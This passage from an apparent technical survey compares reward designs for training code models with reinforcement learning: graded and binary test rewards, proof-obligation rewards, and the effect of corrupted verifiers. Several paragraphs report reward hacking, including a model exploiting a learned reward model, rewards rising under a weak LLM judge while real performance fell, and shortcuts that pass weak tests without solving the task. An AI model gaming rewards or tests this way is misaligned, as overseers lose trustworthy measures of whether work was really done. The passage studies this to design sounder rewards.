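*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the need for a reference by tracing successful actions on a web page. If clicking a button works, the system finds the resulting chain of function calls. It gives the most credit to the last function in the chain and progressively less to each one before it. It doesn't trace failures because they may be caused by missing code, which can't be traced to a line.

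### Graded rewards that don't count tests

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, used pass fractions to train a reward model that scores programs without running them. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 tests for each question, and the team discarded any that a stronger model's program failed. They paired programs only if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and led by more than 40 percentage points, because a smaller lead might mean little. The sound median program and the wrong one would never form a pair.

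Zeng and colleagues compared this reward model with a binary reward from running the tests. When training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average accuracy across several benchmarks rose from 44.4% to 52.3% with the binary reward, but only to 49.1% with the reward model. They suspect that the code-writing model learned to exploit the reward model. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward model did slightly better, reaching 51.5% compared with 50.9% for the binary reward. The two rewards differ both in whether the code is run and in whether the score is graded, so these results don't show how well rewarding the fraction of tests passed would have worked.

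Graded rewards had a much clearer advantage in the October 2026 work on provably correct code. When a model had to write both a program and its proof, the graded reward led to the 93.5% success rate on DafnyBench mentioned earlier, compared with 71.0% for a binary reward under otherwise identical settings. When the program was already correct and the model only had to supply the missing parts of the proof, the graded reward was only slightly better, at 76.7% compared with 75.2%.

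This reward counts proof obligations rather than tests. An obligation is a statement that the proof checker must establish, such as "the program never reads past the end of the list". The system sets the number of obligations in advance, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones. It also averages over categories of obligation so that a large category doesn't dominate the score. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 points, while an incomplete one can earn at most 1 in total. As in ARBITER's reward, most of the points depend on full success.

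A proof obligation covers every legal input, while a test covers only one. A program that works only on easy inputs can pass most of its tests, but it can't meet an obligation that also covers hard ones. The large gain on DafnyBench is therefore weak evidence that counting passed tests would help as much.

### How many wrong verdicts training can tolerate

Any of these rewards may be wrong, because judges and tests are fallible. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted test results while training Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. They then measured the average share of tests it passed on 90 other problems, this time without corrupting the results.

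The main experiment sometimes reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. Doing this up to 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and 30% lowered it by about two. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model's best score during training fell by about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%.

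Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

When 20% of the test results are wrong, training still pushes in the right direction on average, with 60% of its original strength. At 50%, the test results give no useful direction, but the model still improved somewhat, probably because the researchers did not change the penalty for answers without a code block.

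Errors that affected only some of the attempts at a problem did more harm. The table shows the best scores when the researchers reversed 10% of results in different ways:

| What they reversed together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all attempts | 0.893 |
| All results for all attempts | 0.891 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 |

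A likely reason is that errors in single attempts change how the programs rank, which adds false comparisons to the group. Most settings had only one or two training runs, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern.

A test with a wrong expected output affects all attempts, and that kind of error was less harmful here. But the researchers drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so many of them could cancel out, whereas a real faulty test has the same error every time.

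Plesner and colleagues also replaced test execution with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the rewards kept rising while the trained model's real performance fell. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one's "pass" verdicts were more often wrong. The researchers couldn't determine whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections in general, because swapping the two error rates in their experiment produced the same training signal.

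Weak tests can cause a similar failure even if every result is accurate. A model trained against them can learn to pass the tests without doing the task, because a shortcut that passes earns the same reward as a real solution. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed also rewards shortcuts that pass only some of the tests, whereas a binary reward requires a shortcut to pass all of them.
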